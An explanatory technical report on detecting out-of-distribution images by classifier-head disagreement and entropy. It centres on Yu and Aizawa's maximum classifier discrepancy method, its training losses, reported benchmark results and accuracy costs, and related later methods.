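# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs by entropy and disagreement between classifier heads, and what it costs in accuracy

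## What do entropy and disagreement say about an unfamiliar input?

An image classifier assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is recognising inputs that do not come from the distribution of the classifier's training data, so that a person or a second program can handle them. Some detectors compare the outputs of several classifiers for the same task and treat a large difference as a sign that the input is unfamiliar.

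Food-101 is a collection of photographs of 101 popular dishes, with 750 training pictures of each. Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a street to a classifier trained on these pictures. The classifier should decline to answer, but an ordinary one can only choose among the dishes, so it returns one of them, sometimes with a probability near 100%. Yu and Aizawa (2019) ran almost exactly this test in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection by Maximum Classifier Discrepancy*. They used Food-101 for the familiar pictures and crops from two general image collections, one of them a collection of scenes, for the unfamiliar ones.

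### The network and its two tasks

A neural classifier has a backbone and a head. The backbone, or feature extractor, turns the picture into a list of numbers, its features. The head is a small classifier that turns those features into one score per class, the logit $z_k$ for class $k$. Several heads can share one backbone, and in Yu and Aizawa's network each of the two heads is a single layer of weights. The softmax function then converts the $K$ logits into probabilities:

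$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

These probabilities always add up to 1, so for the street photograph, the 101 dishes share all the probability and none is left for "not food". The exponential also exaggerates small leads. With two classes, a logit lead of 5 gives the leading class a probability of 99.3%. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attribute the frequency of very confident outputs to this growth, where "confident" means only that the highest probability is close to 1. A decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest probability, and the label differs on either side of it.

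In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the same distribution, and the same classes, as the training data. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for comparing detectors, sets two goals for a system: to classify ID inputs correctly, and to decide whether each input is ID or out-of-distribution (OOD). For the second goal, the system computes a score, a single number that should be higher for more unusual inputs, and flags any input whose score is above a threshold.

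Some OOD inputs are harder to detect than others. For the food classifier, a photograph of a street is far-OOD because it is plainly different from anything in the training data, while a dish missing from the list of 101 is near-OOD. A blurred photograph of a listed dish is an example of covariate shift, in which an input's appearance changes but its class stays the same. A good system should still name the dish, so most tests of detectors count an input as OOD only when it belongs to none of the trained classes.

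### Entropy, distance and mutual information

Predictive entropy measures how evenly a classifier spreads its probability over the classes:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k.$$

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all $K$ classes have equal probability. With natural logarithms, that maximum is 0.693 for two classes and about 4.62 for 101. Ideally, a street photograph would lead the classifier to spread probability evenly over the dishes, which would give a high entropy.

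The simplest measure of disagreement between two heads with outputs $p^{(1)}$ and $p^{(2)}$ is the L1 distance, $\sum_k |p^{(1)}_k - p^{(2)}_k|$. It ranges from 0, when the outputs are identical, to 2, when the heads put all their probability on different classes. *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang, 2020) uses half of this distance, called the total variation distance, and averages it over all pairs when there are more than two classifiers.

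Mutual information is a little less direct. For an ensemble, meaning several classifiers for the same task, with $M$ members and average prediction $\bar p$, it is

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\big(p^{(m)}\big),$$

the entropy of the average minus the average of the entropies. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give an equivalent form, the average divergence of each member's prediction from $\bar p$, and from that form it is clear that $I$ is zero exactly when all members output the same probabilities. The measure comes from Bayesian statistics; *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) traces it back to work by MacKay in 1992. There the model's parameters are themselves uncertain, and $I$ is the amount by which knowing them would reduce the uncertainty about the label. For two heads it is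 plain arithmetic on their outputs.

Take two classes, ramen and pho, and four pairs of outputs:

| Head 1 | Head 2 | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.562 | 0.347 | 0.216 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

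When both heads output (0.5, 0.5), their average is also (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 0.693. Each head's own entropy is also 0.693, so the mutual information is zero. When the heads output (1, 0) and (0, 1), the average and its entropy are the same as before, but each head's own entropy is zero, so the mutual information is 0.693.

A detector that uses only the entropy of the average cannot separate these two cases. Malinin and Gales (2018) argue in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* that high entropy can come from an ID input where two classes overlap or from an input far from the training data, and that only the spread between members can help tell which. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, give the example of a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7. Such a digit is familiar, and it has high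 entropy but low mutual information.

If one head outputs (1, 0) and the other (0.5, 0.5), the first is certain and the second is undecided. Maximum classifier discrepancy (MCD), Yu and Aizawa's two-head method, trains its heads towards this pattern on unfamiliar inputs. Such an input has a lower entropy of the average output than one on which both heads are undecided, but a higher mutual information and a larger L1 distance between the heads' outputs.

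None of these measures flags an input when both heads output (1, 0). As Smith and Gal note, mutual information can never exceed the entropy of the average prediction, so both are low when that average is confident. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) base a general objection on such cases in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A classifier for cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane if the airplane has the features that separate cats from dogs, because training gave the classifier no reason to learn features that identify airplanes. Uncertainty about which trained class fits differs from uncertainty about whether any of them fits.

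Wimmer and colleagues argue that mutual information measures conflict more than ignorance. In base-2 logarithms, two members that are certain of opposite classes give the maximum of 1.00. If every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely, which is the usual way to represent knowing nothing, mutual information is only 0.28. It also depends on where the outputs lie, even when the distance between them is the same. The pair (0.5, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.3) and the pair (0.8, 0.2) and (1, 0) both have an L1 distance of 0.4, but in natural logarithms their mutual information is 0.021 and 0.075. Two reasonable measures of disagreement can therefore rank the same inputs differently.

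Unfamiliar inputs also do not reliably make confident networks disagree. Wimmer and colleagues trained ten networks to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and then gave them random polygons. The total uncertainty rose, as it should, but the rise came from higher entropy in the individual networks' predictions as well as from disagreement between them.

### Why classifiers can differ where they had no labels

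Training constrains a classifier's outputs only at the training inputs, and many decision boundaries fit the same labels. For example, suppose the backbone produces two features, with every training picture of ramen at (−1, 0) and every picture of pho at (1, 0). Suppose also that a head's logit for pho exceeds its logit for ramen by $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. Training adjusts $w_1$ until the head classifies the pictures correctly. The gradient for $w_2$ is proportional to $x_2$, which is zero on every training picture, so training leaves $w_2$ at its random starting value.

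One head may then end with weights (3, 2) and another with (3, −2). On the training pictures, both give the right dish a probability of 95%. On an unfamiliar input at (0, 5), the lead is +10 for the first head and −10 for the second. Each head gives its predicted dish a probability of almost 100%, but the two heads predict different dishes, so the mutual information is close to 0.693.

If the unfamiliar input is at (5, 0) instead, the disagreement vanishes, because both heads classify it as pho with a lead of +15. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, would also remove the disagreement at (0, 5). It would shrink $w_2$ towards zero in both heads and leave them without a clear prediction there, with high entropy and no mutual information.

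In real networks, heads sometimes do disagree more on OOD inputs than on ID inputs. Yu and Aizawa started two heads from random parameters and trained them only on the labels of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For most OOD pictures from two other collections, the L1 distance between the heads' outputs was then larger than for the ID pictures. Malinin and Gales write that ensemble methods in general aim for members that agree near the training data and diverge far from it, but that this is hard to guarantee for deep networks.

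*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) proves that if one input feature of a ReLU network grows without limit, the highest softmax probability, the entropy, the variance between members and the mutual information all settle at fixed values, provided that every feature affects every logit. ReLU units pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero. A network built from them divides the input space into finitely many regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input. As the feature grows, the input eventually stays inside a single region, where the logits go to plus or minus infinity and the softmax probabilities stop changing.

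Under the theorem, those values need not be low. In the constructed case, the mutual information settles near 0.693 as the second feature grows and near 0 as the first one does. The theorem rules out a measure that keeps rising with distance from the training data. Since pixels have a limited range, the result applies more directly to data such as patient records, where a value can be far out of range, than to photographs.

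More training data can make disagreement worse at detecting OOD inputs. As ID data accumulates, the range of models compatible with it narrows, and Li and colleagues point out that disagreement between those models must shrink everywhere, including on OOD inputs. They fitted a Bayesian last layer to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks, and as the training set grew, detection worsened towards that of a single classifier. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) reports that disagreement between random forests collapses in a similar way as each forest gains trees. In both results, the members differ by chance, through sampling or initialisation. Training can also encourage variety directly. In a two-dimensional test by Ulmer and Cinà, an ensemble trained this way had fewer wide regions of constant uncertainty than an ordinary one.

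### Scoring a detector

The usual measure of a detector's performance is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector ranks a random OOD input as more unusual than a random ID input. Random guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Computing the AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold and, as Hendrycks and Gimpel show, its value is the same whether OOD or ID inputs count as "positive".

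FPR95, the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate, depends on whether ID or OOD inputs count as positive, and papers differ on this. Li and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of ID inputs and report the share of OOD inputs that the system then accepts. We use FPR95 in this sense below. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) treats OOD inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs.

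FPR95 can differ greatly depending on whether ID or OOD inputs count as positives. Suppose a detector scores 90 of 100 OOD inputs above every ID input and the other 10 below every ID input. A threshold that keeps 95% of ID inputs lets those 10 through, so FPR95 is 10%. A threshold that catches 95 of the OOD inputs must be lower than every ID score, so FPR95 is 100%. The AUROC is 90% either way. Zhang and colleagues define the metric as the false-positive rate at a 95% true-*negative* rate, which, taken literally, is always 5%.

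ID accuracy is the share of ID test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. It measures the first of the two goals and is computed without the detector. At a threshold that keeps 95% of ID inputs, the system rejects one real dish in twenty, however accurate the classifier is.

The oldest baseline for these numbers is Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector, which flags an input when its highest softmax probability is low. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". The method is post-hoc, meaning it computes a score from an already trained classifier without changing the weights or predictions, so ID accuracy stays the same. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the divergence of the output from a uniform distribution, which equals $\log K$ minus the entropy, and its results closely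 tracked those of the highest probability.

A misleading probability can still make a usable score. In their experiments, a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, but it tended to give real digits even more, so confidence separated the two with an AUROC of 90%. Confidence worked much less well for a program that labels parts of speech. The program was trained on newspaper text, and the AUROC for recognising words from blogs was 61%.

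The baseline has aged well. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark it gives these results:

| Training data | ID accuracy | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 95.06% | 88.03% | 90.73% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 77.25% | 80.27% | 77.76% |
| ImageNet-1K (1,000 classes) | 76.18% | 76.02% | 85.23% |

On CIFAR-100, this score detects far-OOD inputs less well than near-OOD inputs, although far-OOD inputs are supposedly easier. In 2025, Li and colleagues still described the method as highly competitive, partly as a criticism of the field. Scores of this type, including entropy, had an average FPR95 of over 60% across 14 ImageNet models. Familiar but ambiguous pictures cause some of the difficulty. When the ID set contained only ImageNet photographs to which several labels apply, the AUROC against OOD pictures fell to about 60%.

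### Four kinds of training data

An AUROC means little unless you know what data the detector's designers had. Țifrea and colleagues sort methods by the data available, and four situations matter most.

In the strictest setting, methods such as the softmax baseline and ordinary ensembles train only on labelled ID data. A second group of methods also trains on known outliers, which are pictures already identified as not belonging to the ID data. Outlier exposure (OE), for example, trains a classifier to give near-uniform probabilities on these pictures. Zhang and colleagues require that the outliers share no classes with the OOD test inputs, since otherwise the test would be trivial. Țifrea and colleagues object that the approach depends on the training outliers resembling those that appear later, which nobody can know in advance.

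An unlabelled mixture of ID and OOD inputs gives less information about each picture but is often closer to the real problem. Țifrea and colleagues imagine a hospital that collects a week of unlabelled chest X-rays, a few of which may show a new disease. The hospital can still use the batch to adapt its detector, then apply the detector to the following week's patients.

Finally, the unlabelled batch may be the test inputs themselves, which makes the method transductive. Yu and Aizawa used all or part of their test data this way. This is legitimate when the task is to sort a batch already collected, as the hospital might, but a food app that must answer each user immediately has no such batch. A high score on inputs the method has already used is also weaker evidence of how well it will do on new ones.

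Yu and Aizawa used *labels* from the test distribution. They tuned their settings on 1,000 pictures set aside from each test collection and marked as ID or OOD. Țifrea and colleagues count this as advance knowledge of the OOD data, and Zhang and colleagues warn that tuning on test OOD data gives overoptimistic results.

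## How are two heads trained to disagree on unfamiliar inputs?

Yu and Aizawa adapted their method from one that Saito, Watanabe and colleagues introduced for the opposite purpose in *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017). The earlier method trains two heads to disagree so that the backbone can learn to remove the disagreement. Domain adaptation means making a classifier work on a new kind of picture without new labels. For example, a developer may have labelled photographs of house numbers (the source domain) and unlabelled handwritten digits (the target domain). Both contain the same ten digits, but a classifier trained only on the house numbers got 67.1% of the handwritten digits right.

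### From aligning two domains to telling them apart

Saito and colleagues repeat three steps. Step A trains the backbone and both heads to classify the labelled source pictures. Step B keeps the backbone fixed and trains the heads to give different outputs on the target pictures, while they still classify the source pictures correctly. Step C keeps the heads fixed and trains the backbone to make those outputs similar again. They measure the difference between the outputs as the L1 distance divided by the number of classes. On the handwritten digits, the full procedure raised accuracy to 96.2%.

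Step B is needed even though the disagreement it creates is later removed. Both heads fit the same source pictures, and without Step B they can end up nearly identical. Identical heads agree on every picture, so their agreement on a target picture is no evidence that its features resemble those of the source pictures.

The procedure also has a basis in theory. A theorem by Ben-David and colleagues bounds the error $R_T(h)$ of a classifier $h$ on the target domain:

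$$R_T(h) \le R_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d(S,T) + \lambda.$$

Here $R_S(h)$ is the error on the source domain, and $\lambda$ is a constant that Saito and colleagues assume to be small. Half of $d(S,T)$ is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers, between a pair's disagreement rate on target inputs and its disagreement rate on source inputs. Two classifiers that both classify the source correctly rarely disagree there, so for them the difference is roughly their disagreement rate on the target. Step B searches for the pair of heads that disagrees most on the target, and Step C changes the features until even that pair agrees.

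Saito and colleagues illustrated this with two interlocking crescents of points as the source classes and the same crescents, rotated by 30 degrees, as the target. After training on the source alone, the heads had nearly the same decision boundaries. Training with Steps A and B but not Step C made the heads disagree on much of the target. Adding Step C made their predictions nearly the same again, and most were correct.

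Yu and Aizawa leave out Step C, which would reduce the disagreement that an OOD detector needs. Some of their unlabelled pictures belong to none of the trained classes. Step C could move the features of a street photograph towards those of ramen, which would hide the difference that the detector is supposed to find.

The target points in the crescents example belonged to the trained classes, yet the heads learned to disagree on them. Training for disagreement picks out unlabelled inputs that differ from the labelled ones, but by itself it can't distinguish a new class from a familiar class whose appearance has changed.

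### The training procedure

Yu and Aizawa first train the backbone and both heads on labelled ID pictures. The loss is the usual cross-entropy, summed over the heads:

$$L_{\text{sup}} = -\frac{1}{|X_{\text{in}}|}\sum_{x \in X_{\text{in}}} \sum_{i=1}^{2} \log p_i(y \mid x),$$

where $X_{\text{in}}$ is the set of labelled pictures and $p_i(y \mid x)$ is the probability that head $i$ gives to the right class. This pre-training takes 200 or 300 epochs, depending on the network, where an epoch is one pass through the training data.

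Ten epochs of fine-tuning follow, with two steps for each small batch of pictures. Step A is more of the same: it lowers $L_{\text{sup}}$ on labelled pictures. Step B takes equal numbers of labelled and unlabelled pictures and lowers $L_{\text{sup}} + L_{\text{unsup}}$, where

$$L_{\text{unsup}} = \max\!\left(m - \frac{1}{|X_{\text{ul}}|}\sum_{x \in X_{\text{ul}}} \big[H(p_1(x)) - H(p_2(x))\big],\; 0\right), \qquad m = 1.2,$$

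and $X_{\text{ul}}$ is the set of unlabelled pictures.

The expression in square brackets is the first head's entropy minus the second head's. If its average over the batch is 0.5, this part of the loss is 0.7, and the update pushes the first head towards equal probabilities for all classes and the second towards certainty about one class. Once the average exceeds the margin $m$, this part of the loss is zero and no longer affects the heads. Yu and Aizawa include the margin to prevent overfitting.

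The unlabelled images were test images, although Step B did not use their labels. Yu and Aizawa's code, which YU1ut published as *UOOD-MCD*, fine-tunes a separate network for each combination of network design, ID collection and OOD collection. Two designs, two ID collections and five OOD collections make 20 networks, each adapted to the kind of OOD image it is tested on.

The unlabelled pictures in step B are not marked as familiar or unfamiliar, and $L_{\text{unsup}}$ treats them all alike. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes the step by its intended result, maximising the discrepancy on outliers while preserving consistency on inliers, but that separation has to come from the labelled loss, $L_{\text{sup}}$. An unlabelled picture of ramen has features much like those of the labelled ramen pictures. If the first head's probabilities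 become more even for the unlabelled picture, they will probably become more even for the labelled ones too, which raises $L_{\text{sup}}$. A street photograph may have features unlike those of any labelled picture, in which case the heads can change their outputs for it without raising $L_{\text{sup}}$ much.

In the earlier example with two features, the training pictures of ramen and pho lie at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the unfamiliar input lies at (0, 5). If the heads have weights (3, 2) and (3, 1), both classify the unfamiliar input as pho with a probability above 99%, and the L1 distance between their outputs is only about 0.01. Step B can reduce the first head's second weight to zero and increase the second head's. Neither change affects the outputs for the training pictures, because the pictures' second feature is zero. For the unfamiliar input, the first head now outputs (0.5, 0.5)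 while the second still gives pho a probability above 99%, so the distance rises to about 1.

An unfamiliar input at (5, 0) is harder to handle because the first head can give ramen and pho equal probability there only if its first weight goes to zero. It would then give them equal probability for every picture of ramen and pho. The labelled loss prevents that, so the backbone has to move the input's features elsewhere. Saito and colleagues keep the backbone fixed in their Step B, whereas Yu and Aizawa describe no such restriction and train the whole network. Fine-tuning also moves the decision boundaries for familiar pictures, and Yu and Aizawa report a 5% drop in classification accuracy. They propose to avoid this drop by keeping the original classifier to predict the class.

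### Why detection uses a different measure

The quantity $H(p_1) - H(p_2)$ is not a symmetric measure of disagreement. Its sign changes when the heads swap roles, and it ignores which classes receive the probability. With ten classes, the extreme cases are:

| Head 1 | Head 2 | $H(p_1) - H(p_2)$ | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | Certain of class A | 2.30 | 1.8 |
| Certain of class A | Equal probabilities | −2.30 | 1.8 |
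| Certain of class A | Certain of class B | 0 | 2 |
| Certain of class A | Certain of class A | 0 | 0 |
| Equal probabilities | Equal probabilities | 0 | 0 |

Two heads that are certain of different classes disagree as much as possible, yet the training quantity is zero, just as it is for two identical outputs. Yu and Aizawa note that it leaves out the differences in individual classes. For detection they therefore use the L1 distance and flag an input when

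$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} |p_1(k \mid x) - p_2(k \mid x)| > \delta.$$

This rule catches the pattern that training produces, and also any outright conflict between the heads that arises by chance.

In the ideal OOD case, the first head gives each of the $K$ classes a probability of $1/K$ and the second gives one class a probability of 1. The heads differ by $1 - 1/K$ on that class and by $1/K$ on each of the other $K - 1$ classes, so the distance is

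$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right) + \frac{K-1}{K} = 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right).$$

In the ideal OOD case, the distance is 1.8 for 10 classes and 1.98 for 100. In the ideal ID case, the heads agree and the distance is 0. Yu and Aizawa suggest a threshold of 1.0, roughly halfway between the two, and consider it an advantage of their method that such a simple value works. The heads can differ a fair amount on familiar pictures without exceeding this threshold. If both favour the same dish, one with a probability of 0.9 and the other with 0.6, the distance is at most 0.8. But for a classifier with only two classes, the ideal OOD case gives a distance of exactly 1.0, so the rule would miss it.

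The trained networks came close to the ideal. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and resized TinyImageNet pictures as the OOD data, the first head's highest probability on OOD pictures was mostly near 1/100 and the second head's was near 1. On ID pictures, the two heads' highest probabilities were almost the same. With cropped TinyImageNet pictures as the OOD data, the average entropy difference between the heads was 0.05 on ID pictures and 3.08 on OOD pictures, out of a possible 4.61.

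It is unclear whether the entropy difference is the best training loss. Yu and Aizawa vary the unlabelled data in their ablations but not the loss, so they don't compare the entropy difference with the L1 distance, which Saito and colleagues train their heads on directly in Step B.

### The reported results

Yu and Aizawa trained two standard image networks, DenseNet and Wide ResNet, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The OOD pictures came from TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, and from two collections of scenes, LSUN and iSUN. All were cropped or shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, the size of the CIFAR pictures. A few classes occur in both the ID and the OOD collections, which they accepted to keep their results comparable with earlier ones.

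They compared MCD with two earlier detectors. ODIN, by Liang, Li and Srikant, divides the logits of a trained classifier by a large constant and slightly alters each input to raise its highest probability, which tends to help ID inputs more than OOD inputs. The other was an ensemble of five networks, each of which treats a different part of the training data as OOD. These are the FPR95 values for DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100:

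| OOD pictures | ODIN | Leave-out ensemble | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 20.6% | 8.8% | 0.2% |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 43.1% | 20.6% | 1.9% |
| LSUN, cropped | 21.9% | 16.2% | 0.3% |
| LSUN, resized | 43.2% | 13.1% | 0.4% |
| iSUN, resized | 45.4% | – | 1.3% |

The 1.9% for resized TinyImageNet is MCD's worst result across the 20 combinations of network, ID data and OOD data. MCD's AUROC never fell below 99.6%. On resized TinyImageNet, the AUROC was 71.6% for the softmax baseline, 90.7% for ODIN and 96.3% for the ensemble.

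Yu and Aizawa gave the competing methods two heads as well, so the extra head does not explain the gap. But those methods were trained only on labelled ID pictures, while MCD was also trained on the unlabelled test pictures. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the extra data from the effect of the loss. A fairer competitor would have used the same unlabelled pictures in some other way.

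Further tests, with CIFAR-100 as the ID data, varied the numbers of ID and OOD pictures in the unlabelled set. Detection error is the average of two error rates (missed OOD inputs and wrongly flagged ID inputs) at the best possible threshold. With 9,000 ID and 9,000 OOD pictures in the unlabelled set, the error was 0.7%. With 1,000 of each, it was 1.5%, although most of the 18,000 pictures in the evaluation were then new to the network. The error rose more when only OOD pictures were scarce, reaching 3.8% with 9,000 ID and 500 OOD pictures, but this was still below the ensemble's 6.6% on the same pair of datasets.

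The method also worked when the OOD pictures in training and testing came from different collections. Training with cropped TinyImageNet pictures and testing on cropped LSUN pictures gave an error of 0.5%, and the reverse gave 0.7%. This is the best evidence in the paper that the heads learn more than the particular OOD pictures in the unlabelled set, but it's limited. Both collections consist of small crops from general photographs, and a network that learned to recognise such crops would do well on either.

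The food test from the beginning of the report had similar results. With Food-101 as the ID data and cropped TinyImageNet pictures as the OOD data, FPR95 was 48.2% for ODIN, 36.7% for the ensemble and 0.1% for MCD. Yu and Aizawa ran a second test with DeepFashion, a collection of clothing pictures in 50 classes, where the three values were 57.7%, 6.1% and 0.4%. With cropped LSUN pictures as the OOD data, MCD's FPR95 was 0.1% for food and 0.2% for fashion.

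The subject matter of these tests resembles a real application, but all the pictures were again reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, and the OOD data were general objects and scenes. Neither test was designed to measure how well MCD detects near-OOD inputs, such as dishes that are not on the list.

### Choosing which inputs to push apart

Because $L_{\text{unsup}}$ acts on the average of a batch, it also pushes the heads apart on unlabelled ID pictures. Two later methods are designed to treat inputs that probably belong to known classes differently from those that probably don't.

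The first comes from Yu, Hashimoto and Ushiku (2021), who returned to domain adaptation in *Divergence Optimization for Noisy Universal Domain Adaptation*. In their setting, some target pictures belong to new classes and some source labels are wrong. They started from the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure that is zero only when two outputs are equal:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_1 \| p_2) + D_{\text{KL}}(p_2 \| p_1) = \big[H(p_1, p_2) + H(p_2, p_1)\big] - \big[H(p_1) + H(p_2)\big],$$

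where $H(p, q) = -\sum_k p_k \log q_k$ is the cross-entropy. Because of the minus sign, raising this divergence favours low entropy in both heads. Yu and colleagues argue that neither head should be confident about a picture from an unknown class, so they change the minus to a plus. The resulting "joint divergence" favours high entropy in both heads, whereas MCD raises the entropy of one and lowers that of the other.

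Their loss also treats each picture separately. With $K$ source classes, it raises the sum of the two cross-entropies if that sum is above $\log K + 1$, lowers it if it is below $\log K - 1$, and does not change it in between. It treats the sum of the two entropies the same way. For 20 classes, the limits are about 4.0 and 2.0. Doubtful pictures don't affect this part of the training until their sums pass one of these limits.

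At test time, the detector flags a picture as unknown if the sum of the cross-entropies exceeds $\log K$. If both heads give every class the same probability, the sum is $2\log K$, so the picture is flagged even though the L1 distance is zero. The detector therefore responds to shared uncertainty as well as to disagreement.

Yu and colleagues also reuse Saito's Steps B and C, but in Step C they align only pictures with a low cross-entropy sum. In one test on Office, a collection with 31 classes of objects, they made 20% of the source labels wrong. Their accuracy, averaged over the known classes and one "unknown" class, was 91.2%, against 86.1% for the best competitor. On the larger OfficeHome collection, with the same kind of label errors, it was 76.1%, slightly below a competitor's 77.3%. *Noisy Universal Domain Adaptation via Divergence Optimization for Visual Recognition* (Yu, Hashimoto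 and Ushiku, 2023) later extended the method to allow more than two heads. It also offers a single-head version with dropout, which switches off random units so that repeated passes give different outputs.

*Dirichlet-Based Coarse-to-Fine Example Selection For Open-Set Annotation* (Wang, Zong and colleagues, 2024) uses two heads to choose pictures for human labelling. The method has to avoid pictures outside the known classes, because labels for them would be wasted. It first trains the backbone to make the heads agree, with the heads fixed, and then trains the heads to disagree, with the backbone fixed. A weight for each picture is meant to focus the first step on known classes and the second on unknown ones.

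Wang and colleagues compare the heads' evidence, their term for the exponentials of the logits before softmax normalises them. In their example, a cat and a lynx both get a softmax probability of about 57% for "cat", but the cat has evidence of 10 for that class and the lynx only 5. Softmax discards this difference because its output depends only on the gaps between logits.

With the published settings, however, the weights do little to select pictures. The weight in the second step is $\sigma(U + 5)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, and $U$ is an uncertainty that can't be negative. Every picture therefore gets at least 99% of the full weight. In the first step, the weight is at least 91% for up to 100 classes. As in MCD, most of the separation must come from training on the labelled pictures. The complete selection method, which also uses two uncertainty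 scores, did improve the final classifier. On CIFAR-100 with 40% of the pictures from unknown classes, accuracy was 59.9%, compared with 56.2% for the best competitor.

### Keeping the disagreement out of the backbone

Two more recent methods limit which weights the disagreement loss can change. *Diversify and Conquer* (Kong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studies semi-supervised learning where a classifier with only a few labelled pictures uses its own confident predictions as labels for a large unlabelled set. If that set contains pictures from other classes, the classifier trains on wrong labels and its errors reinforce themselves.

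Kong and colleagues' network has one ordinary head for classification and ten additional heads for detection. The ten heads learn the same classes, and a further loss makes their predictions statistically independent across the unlabelled pictures by minimising mutual information, which is how much one head's prediction reveals about another's. This mutual information compares two heads over many inputs, whereas the mutual information defined earlier measures disagreement on a single input and is high when the heads differ.

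For each picture, the method averages $e^{-d}$ over all pairs of heads, where $d$ is the L1 distance between their predictions. The average is 1 if all heads agree, and two heads certain of different classes contribute only 0.14. The method then rescales the averages and gives pictures with low averages less weight in training the main classifier.

Kong and colleagues warn that a loss that makes the heads disagree also works against consistent predictions for the known classes, and could damage the main classifier through the shared backbone. They therefore use this loss to update only the ten heads. The backbone learns from the heads' disagreement indirectly, by training on targets that include an extra "unknown" class, whose probability is 1 minus the agreement score.

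They measured the effect of each part on CIFAR-100, with 50 known classes and ten labelled pictures per class. "Open-set accuracy" here is the average over the known classes and one class for everything unknown:

| Version | Accuracy on known classes | Open-set accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard semi-supervised training | 59.8% | – |
| With ten additional heads | 60.4% | 41.5% |
| With the independence loss as well | 61.3% | 54.9% |
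| Complete method | 65.4% | 63.3% |

Kong and colleagues found that accuracy on known classes rose along with detection, the opposite of what Yu and Aizawa observed. But Yu and Aizawa began with a classifier trained on a full set of labels, which had little to gain from unlabelled pictures, while Kong and colleagues began with 500 labels and used their detector to remove bad examples from training. On CIFAR-10 with ten labels per class, their method's open-set accuracy was 71.5%, below the best competitor's 75.1%. Kong and colleagues suspect the cause was their settings, which they had tuned on CIFAR-100.

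In *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*, Anumasa, Shah and colleagues (2026) train a spiking network in the ordinary way, then freeze the entire backbone and attach five small heads to it. Spiking networks have units that exchange brief on-off pulses, and they can run on low-power hardware, for example in satellites. If the heads learn from labels alone, their predictions can become highly correlated, which Anumasa and colleagues call diversity collapse.

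Anumasa and colleagues' remedy needs no unlabelled or OOD pictures. They blur each training picture with a probability of 30%, and the heads learn to classify the sharp pictures correctly and to disagree on the blurred ones. They measure disagreement by the average divergence of the heads' outputs from their mean, which is the single-input mutual information defined earlier. They chose blur after a trial with five independently trained networks, whose mutual information rose from 0.023 on clean pictures to 0.288 on strongly blurred ones.

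They trained on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite pictures, and used aerial photographs from another collection, UCM, as OOD inputs. The score was the highest probability in the heads' averaged prediction. For a single backbone, the results were:

| Backbone | Heads | ID accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spikformer | One | 97.58% | 89.53% | 43.71% |
| Spikformer | Five, trained to disagree | 97.56% | 94.82% | 23.41% |
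| ResNet19 | One | 98.08% | 88.96% | 44.32% |
| ResNet19 | Five, trained to disagree | 98.08% | 89.90% | 39.19% |

Part of this gain may come from having more heads. To isolate the effect of the disagreement loss, Anumasa and colleagues combined three backbones with five heads each and trained the heads with and without this loss. The loss raised AUROC from 95.10% to 97.12% for Spikformer and from 91.30% to 92.10% for ResNet19, and ID accuracy changed by at most 0.1 percentage points. A frozen backbone thus seems to preserve accuracy, but the benefit for detection depends on the network.

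Mutual information, which measures the heads' disagreement directly, did not always work better than the confidence of their averaged prediction. For the three Spikformer backbones, it gave a lower AUROC on UCM (95.97% against 97.12%) and a higher FPR95 (25.8% against 14.8%). For ResNet19, the two scores performed about equally well. Training heads to disagree can therefore improve a detector that uses only their averaged prediction.

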